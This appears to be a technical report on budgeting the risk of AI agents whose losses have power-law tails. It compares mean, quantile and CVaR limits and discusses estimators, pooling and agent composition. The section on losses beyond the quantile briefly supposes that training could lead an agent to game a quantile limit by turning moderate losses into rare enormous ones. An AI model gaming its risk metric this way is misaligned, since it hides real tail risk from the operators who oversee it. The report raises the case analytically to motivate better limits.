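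An operator who assumes an exact Pareto distribution can estimate the mean more accurately by fitting the tail index a and computing a·m/(a − 1). The error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The improvement comes from assuming that the power law continues past the largest recorded loss, which the operator cannot confirm from the data.

### What a mean budget guarantees

Even a perfectly known mean says little about bad years. The strongest general statement is Markov's inequality, which holds for any loss L that cannot be negative. Outcomes of x or more contribute at least x times their probability to the mean, so

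P(L ≥ x) ≤ E[L] / x.

If the expected annual loss is $300,000, Markov's inequality guarantees that the year's loss will stay below $300,000 / 0.01 = $30 million with at least 99 percent probability. But in the running example, the chance of losing that much in a year is about 1 in 160,000, and the 99 percent quantile is near half a million dollars.

The bound is loose for this agent but cannot be improved without further information. Another agent might cause no loss in 99 years out of 100 and a $30 million loss in the remaining one. Its expected annual loss is also $300,000, so it would meet the same budget. If the operator has only an estimate of the mean, even the Markov bound is not guaranteed, and the previous table suggests that the estimate will usually be too low.

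Mean budgets are unusually easy to divide, because the expected total loss is the sum of the expected individual losses, however strongly those losses depend on each other. An operator can split $300,000 into $0.30 for each of a million actions, or across 50 agents that all run on the same model, and the expected losses still sum to $300,000 even if a shared defect makes every agent fail on the same day. Such a defect greatly changes the chance of a disastrous total, but not the expected total.

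### Estimators built for heavy tails

Statisticians have designed estimators of the mean that are less sensitive to extreme values than the sample mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys the main ones. It compares them by the error bound each satisfies with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts.

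When the variance is finite, the sample mean's error shrinks at the best possible rate as n grows, but its guarantee weakens quickly as δ gets smaller. If an operator knows only σ, the error bound is σ/√(nδ). The best estimators replace 1/δ in this bound with a multiple of log(1/δ), which makes the bound much smaller when δ is one in a million.

The median-of-means estimator does this by splitting the data into k groups, averaging each group and reporting the median of those averages. One enormous loss can distort only the average of its own group, and the median is badly wrong only if about half the averages are. A user who accepts a 1 percent chance of failure needs 8·ln(2/0.01) groups, which rounds up to 43.

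Catoni's estimator instead limits the influence of each loss. The sample mean is the value y at which the differences between the losses and y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator multiplies each difference by a tuning constant and passes it through a function that grows only logarithmically before adding them up, so a scaled difference of 100 counts as about 8.5. In the standard version, the constant depends on the variance or an upper bound on it, so it can't be set when the variance is infinite. *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (2023) credits Lee and Valiant with an estimator that doesn't require knowing the variance in advance but still requires it to be finite.

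Median-of-means survives an infinite variance. Suppose that M, the average of |X − μ|^(1+α), is finite for some α between 0 and 1, where μ is the true mean. For Pareto losses this requires 1 + α to be below the tail index. Lugosi and Mendelson give the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

8·(12·M^(1/α)·ln(1/δ) / n)^(α/(1+α)).

The user can compute the estimate without knowing M, but needs M to compute this bound. M depends heavily on the tail. For a Pareto distribution, the average of X^1.2 is five times larger at a = 1.25 than at a = 1.5, so an operator's uncertainty about the tail index makes the bound uncertain too.

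The exponent α/(1+α) can get close to 1 − 1/a, the sample mean's rate, but cannot exceed it. Lugosi and Mendelson also give a matching lower bound, which shows that for any estimator, some distribution with the same M produces an error of this order. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) proves a very similar limit by a different technique. *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (2020) extends the limit to several means at once, with the number of means divided by n in place of 1/n, so tracking ten types of loss together can require ten times the data for the same overall error.

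Median-of-means allows higher confidence with a smaller increase in the error margin. When a = 1.5, lowering the failure chance from 10 percent to 0.1 percent widens the sample mean's error margin about 22-fold, but the median-of-means bound grows by a factor of only about 1.4 (original calculations that ignore constant factors).

Those constants are large at realistic sample sizes. With the 1,000 events of the running example, a 1 percent failure chance and the most favourable choice of α, the bound is still about $1,600, more than five times the mean of $300. The estimate is also biased, because each of the 43 groups holds only about 23 losses, and the average of so few is usually too low. The median of the group averages comes out near $245, compared with $286 for the ordinary sample mean (again original calculations). Limiting the influence of extreme values makes the estimate steadier,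 but it also tends to underestimate losses, which is the more dangerous error when setting a risk budget.

Bounded losses have finite variance, but an insurer still needs data to price them. Xu and colleagues prove that if no claim exceeds a bound B, an insurer can learn to price an agent from its logs once they record enough tasks. The number of tasks that suffices grows as B to the fourth power, all else equal, so raising B tenfold multiplies that number by 10,000.

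### Whether a risk-neutral deployer needs only the mean

A risk-neutral deployer regards a gamble as equivalent to its expected value. Suppose that each dollar of loss matters equally to such a deployer, that it will still be in business after any loss, and that it pays for all the harm its agent does. If the expected loss is also finite, the agent is worth running exactly when its expected benefit exceeds its expected loss plus the cost of controls. The deployer can then correctly argue that the variance is irrelevant, even if it is infinite.

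Xu and colleagues use a rule of this kind to decide when a person should review an action. A review is worthwhile if it costs no more than the expected claim it prevents. If the expected loss is $0.30 per action, a check that prevents all harm is worth buying at $0.25 but not at $1. Their insurance premium, however, departs from risk-neutral pricing by adding a charge proportional to CVaR, so a deployer who buys cover pays for tail risk regardless of its own attitude to risk.

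The assumption that every dollar counts the same is reasonable when losses are small compared with the firm, but weaker when a loss forces the firm to borrow at a penalty or sell assets quickly. If the cost to the deployer grows like the loss to the power b, its expectation is finite only when b is below the tail index a. With a = 1.5, a cost that grows like the square of the loss has an infinite expectation, and a cost that grows exponentially has one for every power-law tail. The tail index therefore limits how much risk aversion a deployer can express through expected cost.

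A stronger objection is that the firm may not survive. Suppose a firm earns $400,000 a year from the agent in the running example, pays out the expected profit of $100,000 every year and keeps a reserve of $200,000. The chance that a single loss exceeds the reserve is about 1.1 percent a year and 20 percent over 20 years. If losses were exponentially distributed with the same mean, the chance would be practically zero.

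A risk-neutral firm can account for ruin by counting the future profits it would lose if it closed. If those profits are worth $2 million, a 1.1 percent annual chance of ruin costs about $22,000 a year on average, and the agent is still worth running. But the firm needs the probability of a loss above $200,000 to calculate this cost, so the mean loss alone is not enough, even for a risk-neutral firm.

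Limited liability has the opposite effect. A company that owes more than it owns can go bankrupt, and the people it harmed bear the rest of the loss. The deployer's expected cost is therefore the mean loss after capping each loss at the deployer's assets. The table gives original calculations for Pareto losses with a minimum of $100 and a deployer that can pay up to $200,000 per event.

| Tail index | Expected loss per harmful event | Part that the deployer expects to pay |
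|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300 | $296 |
| 1.2 | $600 | $491 |
| 0.8 | infinite | $1,886 |

At a = 1.5 the difference is small. At 1.2 other people bear 18 percent of the expected loss. At 0.8 the deployer's expected cost is under $2,000 per event, although the total expected harm is infinite. Chen and Wang list limited liability among the cases where expected utility still works for infinite-mean losses, because the decision maker's own loss is capped. The cap doesn't reduce the losses other people bear, so a regulator or customer has reason to insist on a budget that counts the whole loss.

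### Infinite expectations

The remaining premise is that the expected loss is finite. The St Petersburg game is the classic case where this premise fails. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives $2^n if this takes n tosses. Each n has probability 2^(−n) and so adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. A risk-neutral player should pay any sum to play, but Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than $20. If the payoffs were losses, they would have a tail index of 1, the largest value at which the mean is infinite.

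Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value the logarithm of money, which makes the game's expected utility finite. Chen and Wang note that the problem returns if the prizes grow faster, because the expected logarithmic utility can then be infinite too. A more practical answer is that no casino can pay unlimited prizes. If the largest prize is 2^30 dollars, about a billion, the game's expected value is $31. Raising the largest prize to about a trillion dollars adds only $10.

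The same approach is less reassuring for agents. Suppose losses start at $100 and an analyst assumes a ceiling on the loss from one event. With a tail index of 1, raising the ceiling from $1 million to $1 billion raises the expected loss per event from $1,021 to $1,712. With an index of 0.8, the same change raises it from about $2,800 to $12,200 (original calculations). A mean budget for such an agent therefore depends on the assumed ceiling. It is meaningful only if somebody enforces that ceiling, which also makes the variance finite.

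The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that expectations can be infinite even when the underlying process has no heavy tail. He considered a society that is unsure how variable its future consumption will be. Even if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, learning the curve's width from limited data leaves a predictive distribution with power-law tails, just as an unknown average turned exponential losses into a power law earlier. He used a standard utility function, under which an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) at consumption level C, for some positive η. If y is the logarithm of consumption, that value is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. The predictive density shrinks only like a power of y, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite.

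Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost all its present consumption to secure one more guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He limited how bad the worst outcome could be, using a bound related to the value people place on survival, and showed that the answer then depends mainly on that bound, which is very hard to estimate from ordinary data.

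The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considered the second condition implausible, because a society with such preferences would spend almost everything it had to avoid a tiny chance of zero consumption, and real societies do not. If the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, the expectation is finite again and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can proceed.

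Nordhaus's reply is convincing against the literally infinite result. It is weaker against Weitzman's point about the floor, because a finite answer that depends on an arbitrary limit gives little guidance. Neither condition of the theorem holds for a risk-neutral deployer whose losses have a tail index of 1.5, because the expected loss is finite and the deployer does not value money more as it gets poorer. Weitzman's argument becomes relevant for a deployer that could lose everything, or that has seen so few losses that its predicted mean is infinite, as it was after a single loss in the earlier exponential example.

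## Budgets set on a quantile of the loss

A quantile budget limits how often the loss may exceed a given amount. Unlike a budget on the mean or the variance, it is well defined for every tail index. The chance that the loss is at most x approaches 1 as x grows, so it reaches any confidence level p below 1 at some finite x. Chen and Wang note that the quantile is therefore finite even for losses with an infinite mean, where CVaR can be infinite.

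For a single Pareto loss, setting (m/x)^a equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives

quantile = m·(1 − p)^(−1/a).

With a minimum loss of $100, the 99 percent quantile is $464 at a = 3, $2,154 at a = 1.5, $10,000 at a = 1 and $1 million at a = 0.5, so a finite quantile can still be more than the operator could pay.

### One action or a whole year

A quantile budget can be useless if it covers too small a unit, such as a single action. In the running example, 999 actions in 1,000 cause no loss, so the 99.9 percent quantile of a single action's loss is zero. It would still be zero if every harmful event cost $10 million. With the example's original loss sizes, it would jump to about $101 if harmful events became 1 percent more frequent. The 99.99 percent quantile is about $464, found by solving 0.001 × (100/x)^1.5 = 0.0001 for x. The agent still causes about 100 losses a year larger than that.

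The annual loss gives more informative figures. By the single-big-jump principle, the chance that the annual loss exceeds its mean by more than y is roughly the chance that one of the year's losses exceeds y. With N expected harmful events, that is N·(m/y)^a. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for y gives

annual quantile ≈ mean + m·(N/(1 − p))^(1/a).

With N = 1,000 and p = 99 percent, the second term is 100 × 100,000^(2/3), or about $215,000. Adding the mean of $300,000 puts the 99 percent quantile near $515,000. At 99.9 percent, the second term is $1 million and the quantile is about $1.3 million. These first-order approximations ignore how several fairly large losses can combine. They work well in this example, where the next terms in the expansion change the 1 percent chance of a breach by less than a hundredth of its value (an original calculation).

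If the losses were exponential with the same mean, the two quantiles would be about $332,000 and $343,000. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent confidence would then add $11,000 to the reserve, compared with $785,000 for the Pareto losses.

A per-action budget could give similar protection only at an extreme confidence level. To keep the chance that at least one of a million actions causes a loss above $215,000 to 1 percent, each action's chance must be about 1 in 100 million, so the budget would have to limit the 99.999999 percent quantile of a single action's loss.

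Longer horizons make a budget more relevant but harder to check. Emmer and colleagues describe the standard check, which counts breaches. If the quantile forecasts are right, breaches occur independently with probability 1 − p, so their number follows a binomial distribution. In the running example, a 99 percent limit on the daily loss would be about $5,000, and the operator should see three or four breaches a year. A 99 percent limit on the annual loss should be breached once a century. The operator can test the daily limit within a few years, but passing the test gives little information about whether a breach will cost $6,000 or $1 million.

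### Growth with the number of actions

The annual quantile formula also shows how a budget should grow with the deployment. Doubling the number of actions doubles N, so the mean annual loss doubles and the part of the budget above that mean grows by a factor of 2^(1/a). This factor is 1.59 at a = 1.5 and √2, or about 1.41, for thin-tailed losses. The table gives original calculations for 99 percent confidence, with the mean loss per harmful event held at $300.

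| Actions per year | Expected annual loss | Part above the mean, a = 1.5 | Part above the mean, exponential losses | Quantile per action, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $300,000 | $215,000 | $32,000 | $0.52 |
| 2 million | $600,000 | $342,000 | $45,000 | $0.47 |
| 10 million | $3 million | $1 million | $99,000 | $0.40 |
| 100 million | $30 million | $4.6 million | $313,000 | $0.35 |

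The reserve per action falls as the deployment grows, because the part of the reserve above the mean loss grows more slowly than the mean loss itself. But for 100 million actions, the square-root rule would scale $215,000 up to only $2.2 million, less than half the amount needed.

When a is below 1, the loss has no finite mean to separate out, and the whole quantile grows like N^(1/a). At a = 0.8, the 99 percent quantile for a million actions is about $178 million. Doubling the number of actions multiplies that quantile by 2.4, so each additional action adds more to the required reserve than the one before it.

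Dividing the horizon into shorter periods does little to reduce the allowance needed above the expected loss. Suppose the operator in the running example wants 99 percent confidence that no month in the year exceeds its limit. Each monthly limit must then be about $240,000, which covers the month's expected loss of $25,000 plus the entire annual allowance of $215,000. Each month needs the full allowance because the large loss that pushes a year over its limit usually falls in a single month, and the operator does not know which one.

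### Adding up separate budgets

A company with several agents might give each one a separate quantile budget and add them up. The total is a safe limit for the company only if the quantile of the combined loss is no larger than the sum of the separate quantiles, a property called subadditivity. Emmer and colleagues point out that quantiles do not always have this property, so separate limits may not bound the company's overall risk.

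For two independent Pareto losses with the same minimum and tail index, the single-big-jump principle shows when the property holds at high confidence levels. The chance that the sum exceeds x is about 2·(m/x)^a, so its quantile is about m·(2/(1 − p))^(1/a). The separate quantiles add up to 2·m·(1 − p)^(−1/a). Dividing the first by the second gives

2^(1/a) / 2 = 2^(1/a − 1).

As p approaches 1, the ratio tends to about 0.79 when a = 1.5, to 1 when a = 1 and to 1.19 when a = 0.8. Emmer and colleagues cite the general result that, for independent and identically distributed losses with power-law tails, the quantile is subadditive in this limit exactly when the tail index is at least 1.

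The difference becomes large when a company has many agents. Suppose the running example's million actions are split equally among 50 independent agents. Each agent's annual loss has a 99 percent quantile of about $22,000. These quantiles add up to $1.09 million, so the separate budgets are safe but total more than twice the company's quantile of $515,000. With a tail index of 0.8, the separate quantiles add up to only $67 million, while the company's quantile is about $178 million (original calculations).

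Subadditivity can also fail at a tail index above 1, because the result holds only in the limit. In the running example, the 99.9 percent quantile of the loss from each action is zero. Two actions together have almost a 1 in 500 chance of causing harm, and the 99.9 percent quantile of their combined loss is $159. A company that added up the individual quantiles for a million actions would conclude that it needs no reserve.

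If all the agents share a defect and always lose the same amount at the same time, the quantile of their total loss equals the sum of their individual quantiles, whatever the tail index. Separate budgets then add up to the right total, but the company gets no diversification benefit from having many agents.

### Pooling losses with an infinite mean

The proof that pooling increases risk when the mean is infinite comes from Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*. They consider independent Pareto losses X₁, …, Xₙ with the same minimum and a tail index of 1 or less. A firm can bear one of these losses in full or bear shares w₁, …, wₙ of all of them, where the shares are positive and add up to 1. They prove that, for every x above the minimum loss,

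P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x).

Every quantile of the pooled loss is therefore larger than the same quantile of a single loss.

The proof is short for two equal shares when a = 1 and the minimum loss is 1. A single loss then exceeds x with probability 1/x. The average of the two exceeds x whenever either loss exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance that at least one does is

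1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²,

which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. Chen and colleagues use a similar argument for unequal shares and then add further losses one at a time. Heavier tails follow because raising a loss with a = 1 to a power above 1 gives a Pareto loss with a smaller index, and this transformation makes the average of several losses larger relative to a single loss.

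The penalty is small at the boundary, a = 1. With a minimum loss of $100, a single loss exceeds $1,000 with probability 10 percent, and the average of two losses does so with probability 11.5 percent. At $100,000 the probabilities are almost equal (0.1 percent and 0.1004 percent). With a = 0.8, the average remains about 15 percent more likely than a single loss to exceed a high threshold (original calculations).

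A firm in a pool pays only part of each loss, but it pays more often because it shares in every member's losses. When the mean is infinite, the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size. The result also covers losses that occur only if some triggering event happens, which is the usual case for agents. The triggering events can depend on each other, as long as they are independent of the loss sizes.

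The theorem requires identically distributed losses with an infinite mean. They must be independent or negatively related, in the sense that learning one loss is small makes it less likely that the others are small too. The mean must be infinite because a pool of identically distributed losses with a finite mean has the same mean as a single loss, so the pool cannot be more likely than the single loss to exceed a given level, whatever that level is.

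Later work relaxes the other conditions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, show that spreading exposure more evenly across these Pareto losses increases the risk, so holding equal shares of ten agents' losses is riskier than holding equal shares of two. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, allows losses with different distributions. He compares the pool with a "one-basket" alternative, in which the firm bears one whole loss chosen at random, and each loss's probability of being chosen equals its share in the pool. He also places the theorem in a wider pattern, in which pooling always raises the chance of exceeding thresholds near zero and, under certain conditions, raises the chance of exceeding every threshold.

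Although a cap on each loss makes the mean finite, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) prove in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that pooling capped losses remains harmful up to a certain loss level, which is C/n for n losses with equal shares and the same cap C. For two losses with a = 0.8, a minimum of $100 and a cap of $1 million, pooling raises every quantile up to about 99.89 percent. For 100 such losses, the theorem guarantees this only up to about 97.5 percent (original calculations from their theorem). A higher cap extends the range, so losses with a very high cap behave much like uncapped losses.

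The theorem does not apply to the running example, whose tail index is 1.5. It could apply to agents whose losses have heavier tails, since the same 2024 paper lists published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risk. Firms facing such losses would gain nothing by sharing them with one another, as in a mutual insurance pool, but might still gain by transferring them to an outside party with a greater tolerance for risk.

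### Losses beyond the quantile

The main objection to quantile budgets is that they ignore the size of any loss beyond the quantile. Emmer and colleagues consider this more serious than the lack of subadditivity, especially for choosing between risks with different tails. In the running example, one in ten breaches of the 99 percent annual limit brings the year's loss above $1.3 million, and one in a hundred brings it above $4.9 million. Those losses could be a thousand times larger without changing the 99 percent quantile. CVaR is the usual remedy, because it averages the losses beyond the quantile.

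The omission matters more when someone optimizes against the limit. Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), studied an investor who maximizes expected utility while limiting the probability that wealth falls below a set level. The investor insures that level in moderately bad markets but not in the worst ones, where protection is most expensive. Losses in the worst markets can then be larger than without the limit.

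The operator of an AI agent can face a similar choice. Suppose the limit on the 99 percent quantile of annual loss is $500,000, and the agent in the running example narrowly exceeds it. The operator could add an automated check that halves the number of harmful events but has a 0.5 percent chance each year of failing in a way that costs $50 million. The 99 percent quantile would fall to about $365,000, which is within the limit. An operator who looked only at the quantile would install the check, even though it would raise the expected annual loss from $300,000 to $400,000 (original calculations).

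Training that penalizes all breaches of the limit equally, whatever their size, rewards an agent for turning frequent moderate losses into rare enormous ones. The agent can do this only if it has actions that allow it, such as combining many small payments into one large batch. If the operator enforces the limit only after training, the agent has had no chance to adapt to it, but the operator may still choose agents and permissions in a way that has the same effect.

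Basak and Shapiro's investor also knows the probability of every outcome, while a training process has to learn from examples. A failure with a 0.5 percent chance per year occurs about once in 200 million actions at the running example's rate. Training would probably never include such a failure, so the agent is unlikely to learn to seek one. It would not learn to avoid one either, and training would reinforce any habit that reduced ordinary losses, even if that habit made the rare failure worse.

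### Limiting several quantiles

An operator can answer this objection by limiting several quantiles at once. A second limit of $2 million on the 99.9 percent quantile would rule out the automated check, because its $50 million failure occurs more often than once in 1,000 years. The original agent would pass, because its 99.9 percent quantile is $1.3 million.

Setting limits at several breach probabilities also restricts the shape of the tail. For a power law with tail exponent a, reducing the allowed chance of a breach by a factor of ten multiplies the part of the quantile above the mean by 10^(1/a), which is 4.6 at a = 1.5 and 10 at a = 1. If each limit has a tenth of the previous limit's breach probability and allows only 4.6 times as much loss above the mean, an agent that reaches the first limit cannot have a heavier tail than a = 1.5 across the range the limits cover.

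Quantile limits don't restrict the size of losses beyond the highest quantile. A failure with a 0.05 percent annual chance of costing $50 million would pass the 99.9 percent limit, and adding a 99.99 percent limit would leave even rarer failures unrestricted. Each added limit is also harder to verify.

Emmer and colleagues propose checking a CVaR forecast in much the same way. To test the average loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes, they would check the quantiles at 99, 99.25, 99.5 and 99.75 percent and inspect any larger losses by hand. In the running example, these four quantiles average about $640,000, roughly a third less than the true average loss in the worst 1 percent of years. Most of the difference comes from losses above the highest quantile, so the test needs the inspection by hand when tails are heavy.

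### Dividing a quantile budget among agents

Many systems pass a task through several agents in sequence, and the operator may have to decide which agents to use and how much of the budget each one gets. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives an algorithm that does both. The paper represents the possible workflows as a graph in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a sequence of agents that can complete the task. Its "risk budget" is the allowed probability r of exceeding a loss level. The algorithm looks for the path with the smallest (1 − r)-quantile of the loss.

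Their model defines the loss of a path as the largest loss that any of its agents causes, not the sum. This suits requirements such as keeping a drone away from obstacles, where the closest approach matters. When the losses are financial, the maximum leaves out the ordinary losses that also add to the total. In the running example, the 99 percent quantile is about $215,000 for the largest single loss of the year and $515,000 for the annual total.

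The algorithm relies on the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose agent i's loss exceeds a level q with probability at most rᵢ, and the rᵢ add up to r. Then the chance that any agent's loss on the path exceeds q is at most r, so the (1 − r)-quantile of the path's loss is at most q. This holds however strongly the agents' losses depend on each other.

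The remaining problem is to find the best path and the best division of r. Checking every path quickly becomes impractical, because a workflow with 40 successive choices between two routes has about a trillion paths. Shabadi and Alur use dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions to smaller problems. They divide r into d equal units and process the points of the graph in order. For each point and each amount of budget used so far, the algorithm stores only the best partial path. To extend it, the algorithm tries each amount of budget it could give the next agent, runs that agent n times, and takes the corresponding quantile of the sampled losses. With V points in the graph, the work grows in proportion to n·(d + 1)²·V².

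They prove two results. The first accounts for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reported level is no lower than the path's true quantile at confidence 1 − r − γ, where

γ = V·√( ln(2(d + 1)²V²/δ) / (2n) ).

The second concerns how much the union bound overstates the risk. If the agents' losses are independent, then with unlimited samples and budget units, the reported level is no higher than the best path's quantile at confidence 1 − r + r²/2. If the operator asks for the 90 percent quantile (r = 10 percent), the algorithm then reports at most the best path's 90.5 percent quantile.

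Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks, including moving through a series of rooms and handling objects with a robot arm. The agents were controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and r was 20, 10 or 5 percent. Using 10,000 samples, the algorithm chose the same path as an exhaustive search in every task. On new samples, the reported levels held at rates within about three percentage points of the intended confidence. The largest gap was in the 16-room task, where a level meant to hold 80 percent of the time held 82.7 percent of the time. With r at 10 percent in that task, the algorithm gave each of eight agents between 0 and 2.3 percentage points of the budget. The estimates stayed accurate for simulated paths of up to 40 agents.

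The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the 16-room task, whose graph has 13 points, 10,000 samples and 100 budget units give γ = 0.39 at δ = 5 percent. A level reported for 90 percent confidence is therefore guaranteed to hold only about 51 percent of the time. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples (original calculations from the paper's formula). Budgets for costly agent failures usually need at least 99 percent confidence, which leaves even less room for sampling error.

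If the losses are not independent, the estimate is less accurate but still safe. In a test with artificial losses drawn from correlated normal distributions, Shabadi and Alur found that the approximation remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 and broke down when the losses were identical. With identical losses, dividing r equally among eight agents gives the quantile at 1 − r/8 instead of 1 − r. For Pareto losses with a = 1.5, this overstates the required level by a factor of four (8^(2/3), this report's calculation), so an operator whose agents share a model could reserve far more than necessary.

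The tasks also used losses, such as distance and time, that the simulator records exactly. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that agents built on language models may have no well-defined loss function, in which case an operator would need human reviewers or another model to score each run. Such scores can be noisy and expensive, and estimating a high quantile requires a great many of them.

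## Budgets set on the average loss in the tail

A quantile does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it. The usual remedy is CVaR, which averages those losses. The automated check from the previous section halves the number of harmful events but has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a $50 million failure. It lowers the 99 percent quantile of the agent's annual loss to about $365,000 but raises the 99 percent CVaR from about $946,000 to more than $25 million, because the failure occurs in half of the worst 1 percent of years.

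CVaR is finite whenever the mean is, even if the variance is infinite. But when the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the CVaR estimate converges as slowly as the sample mean, and it uses only a small part of the data.

### Definition and the minimization formula

CVaR at confidence level p is the average of all the quantiles above p:

CVaR_p(L) = 1/(1 − p) · ∫ q_u du, with u running from p to 1,

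where q_u is the u-quantile of the loss L. For continuous losses this equals the average loss, given that the loss is at least the p-quantile. As Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out, other definitions can give different results when some loss amounts have a positive probability of their own.

Suppose an agent's annual loss is zero with probability 90 percent, $100,000 with probability 8 percent and $1 million with probability 2 percent. The 95 percent quantile is $100,000. The worst 5 percent of outcomes consist of the 2 percent at $1 million and 3 of the 8 percentage points at $100,000, so

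CVaR = (0.02 × $1,000,000 + 0.03 × $100,000) / 0.05 = $460,000.

The average of all losses of at least $100,000 is $280,000, and the average of only those above $100,000 is $1 million. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes CVaR as a weighted average of the quantile and the mean loss above it. Here the quantile is $100,000 with a weight of 60 percent, and the mean loss above it is $1 million with a weight of 40 percent, so CVaR is $460,000.

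Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a second way to compute it:

CVaR_p(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − p) }.

One can think of t as a reserve. Each dollar in the reserve costs $1, and each dollar of expected loss above the reserve costs 1/(1 − p) dollars, which is $20 at 95 percent. Adding a dollar to the reserve saves P(L > t)/(1 − p) dollars, so it is worthwhile until the chance of a loss above t falls to 1 − p, which happens when t reaches the quantile. In the example, the expression equals $560,000 at t = 0, $460,000 at t = $100,000 and $520,000 at t = $200,000.

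The formula is useful because it doesn't require finding the quantile first. The expression is convex in t, so any local minimum that a numerical search finds is also the global minimum. If an average over sampled losses replaces the expectation, linear programming can minimize the expression. Rockafellar and Uryasev also show that an optimizer can choose t at the same time as the decision that causes the losses, such as the choice of a portfolio.

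### What coherence demands of a budget

A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions, which Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999. Emmer and colleagues state them for losses, writing ρ for the measure.

| Condition | Formula | What it demands of a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) if L₁ never exceeds L₂ | An agent that never loses more than another does not need a larger budget |
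| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | A certain extra cost of $10,000 raises the required budget by $10,000 |
| Homogeneity | ρ(hL) = h·ρ(L) for h ≥ 0 | If every loss doubles, the required budget doubles |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | The budgets of two agents add up to a safe limit for both together |

The mean satisfies all four properties. The variance fails the second because adding a fixed cost to every loss leaves it unchanged, and it fails the third because doubling every loss quadruples it. The quantile fails only subadditivity.

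CVaR is coherent, and the minimization formula gives a short proof that it is subadditive. Let t₁ and t₂ be the reserves that minimize the expression for two separate losses. The combined loss never exceeds t₁ + t₂ by more than the sum of the two separate excesses. A combined reserve of t₁ + t₂ therefore gives a value no higher than the sum of the two CVaRs. The CVaR of the combined loss is the minimum over all reserves, so it is no higher either. The proof holds for any dependence between the losses.

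Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2018), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, compare value-at-risk and CVaR on a pair of bonds that never default together. They calculate that value-at-risk at the 5 percent level is 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, so an investor who minimized value-at-risk would buy only one of them. CVaR is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, well below the 41.8 total of the two bonds' separate CVaRs.

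Safe budgets can still be wasteful. If 50 independent agents share the running example's million actions, each agent's annual loss has a 99 percent CVaR of about $54,000. The 50 CVaRs add up to $2.7 million, nearly three times the company's CVaR of $946,000 (original calculations).

### The Pareto multiplier

For a Pareto loss the u-quantile is m·(1 − u)^(−1/a). Averaging it from p to 1 gives

CVaR_p = m·(1 − p)^(−1/a) / (1 − 1/a) = quantile × a/(a − 1), for a > 1.

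If a is 1 or less, the integral is infinite. The last two columns of the table are original calculations from the formula b^(1 − 1/a), which gives the share of CVaR that comes from the worst fraction b of the tail.

| Tail index | CVaR divided by the quantile | Share from the worst tenth of the tail | Share from the worst thousandth of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 32% | 3% |
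| 1.5 | 3 | 46% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 68% | 32% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 or less | infinite | – | – |

At 99 percent confidence and with a = 1.2, nearly a third of CVaR comes from the worst thousandth of the tail, or one outcome in 100,000. The multiplier is also very sensitive to the tail index, so an error in estimating it changes the budget a great deal.

Under a power law, the ratio of CVaR to the quantile is the same at every confidence level p. For exponential losses, CVaR exceeds the quantile by exactly the mean loss, so the ratio approaches 1 as p rises.

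For the annual loss in the running example, the multiplier applies only to the part of the quantile above the mean. At 99 percent, this part is about $215,000, so CVaR is about $300,000 + 3 × $215,000, or $946,000. If losses were exponential with the same mean, CVaR would be about $337,000, only $5,000 above the corresponding quantile (an original calculation).

### Slow convergence

The standard estimate of CVaR is the average of the largest n·(1 − p) losses in a sample of n. Pareto losses above the quantile again follow a Pareto distribution with the same tail index, and the quantile is their minimum. The operator is therefore estimating the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution from n·(1 − p) losses, and the relative error is proportional to

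(n·(1 − p))^(−(1 − 1/a)).

The operator must estimate the quantile too, but this adds little error. The expression in the minimization formula is flat at its minimum, so a small mistake in t barely changes its value. What remains is the error in the sample average of max(L − t, 0), which has the same tail index as L. When a is between 1 and 2, this error, suitably scaled, follows the skewed stable distribution that also governs the sample mean. A normal confidence interval is then invalid, and the estimate is too low with probability close to 1/a. (This derivation is original and assumes independent losses with a positive density at the quantile.)

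Holzmann and Klar (2015) prove in *Expectile Asymptotics* that sample estimates of expectiles, another family of tail measures, also have a stable limit when the tail index is between 1 and 2. Shevchenko observes that for heavy tails and high confidence levels, quantile estimates usually have much smaller errors than CVaR estimates.

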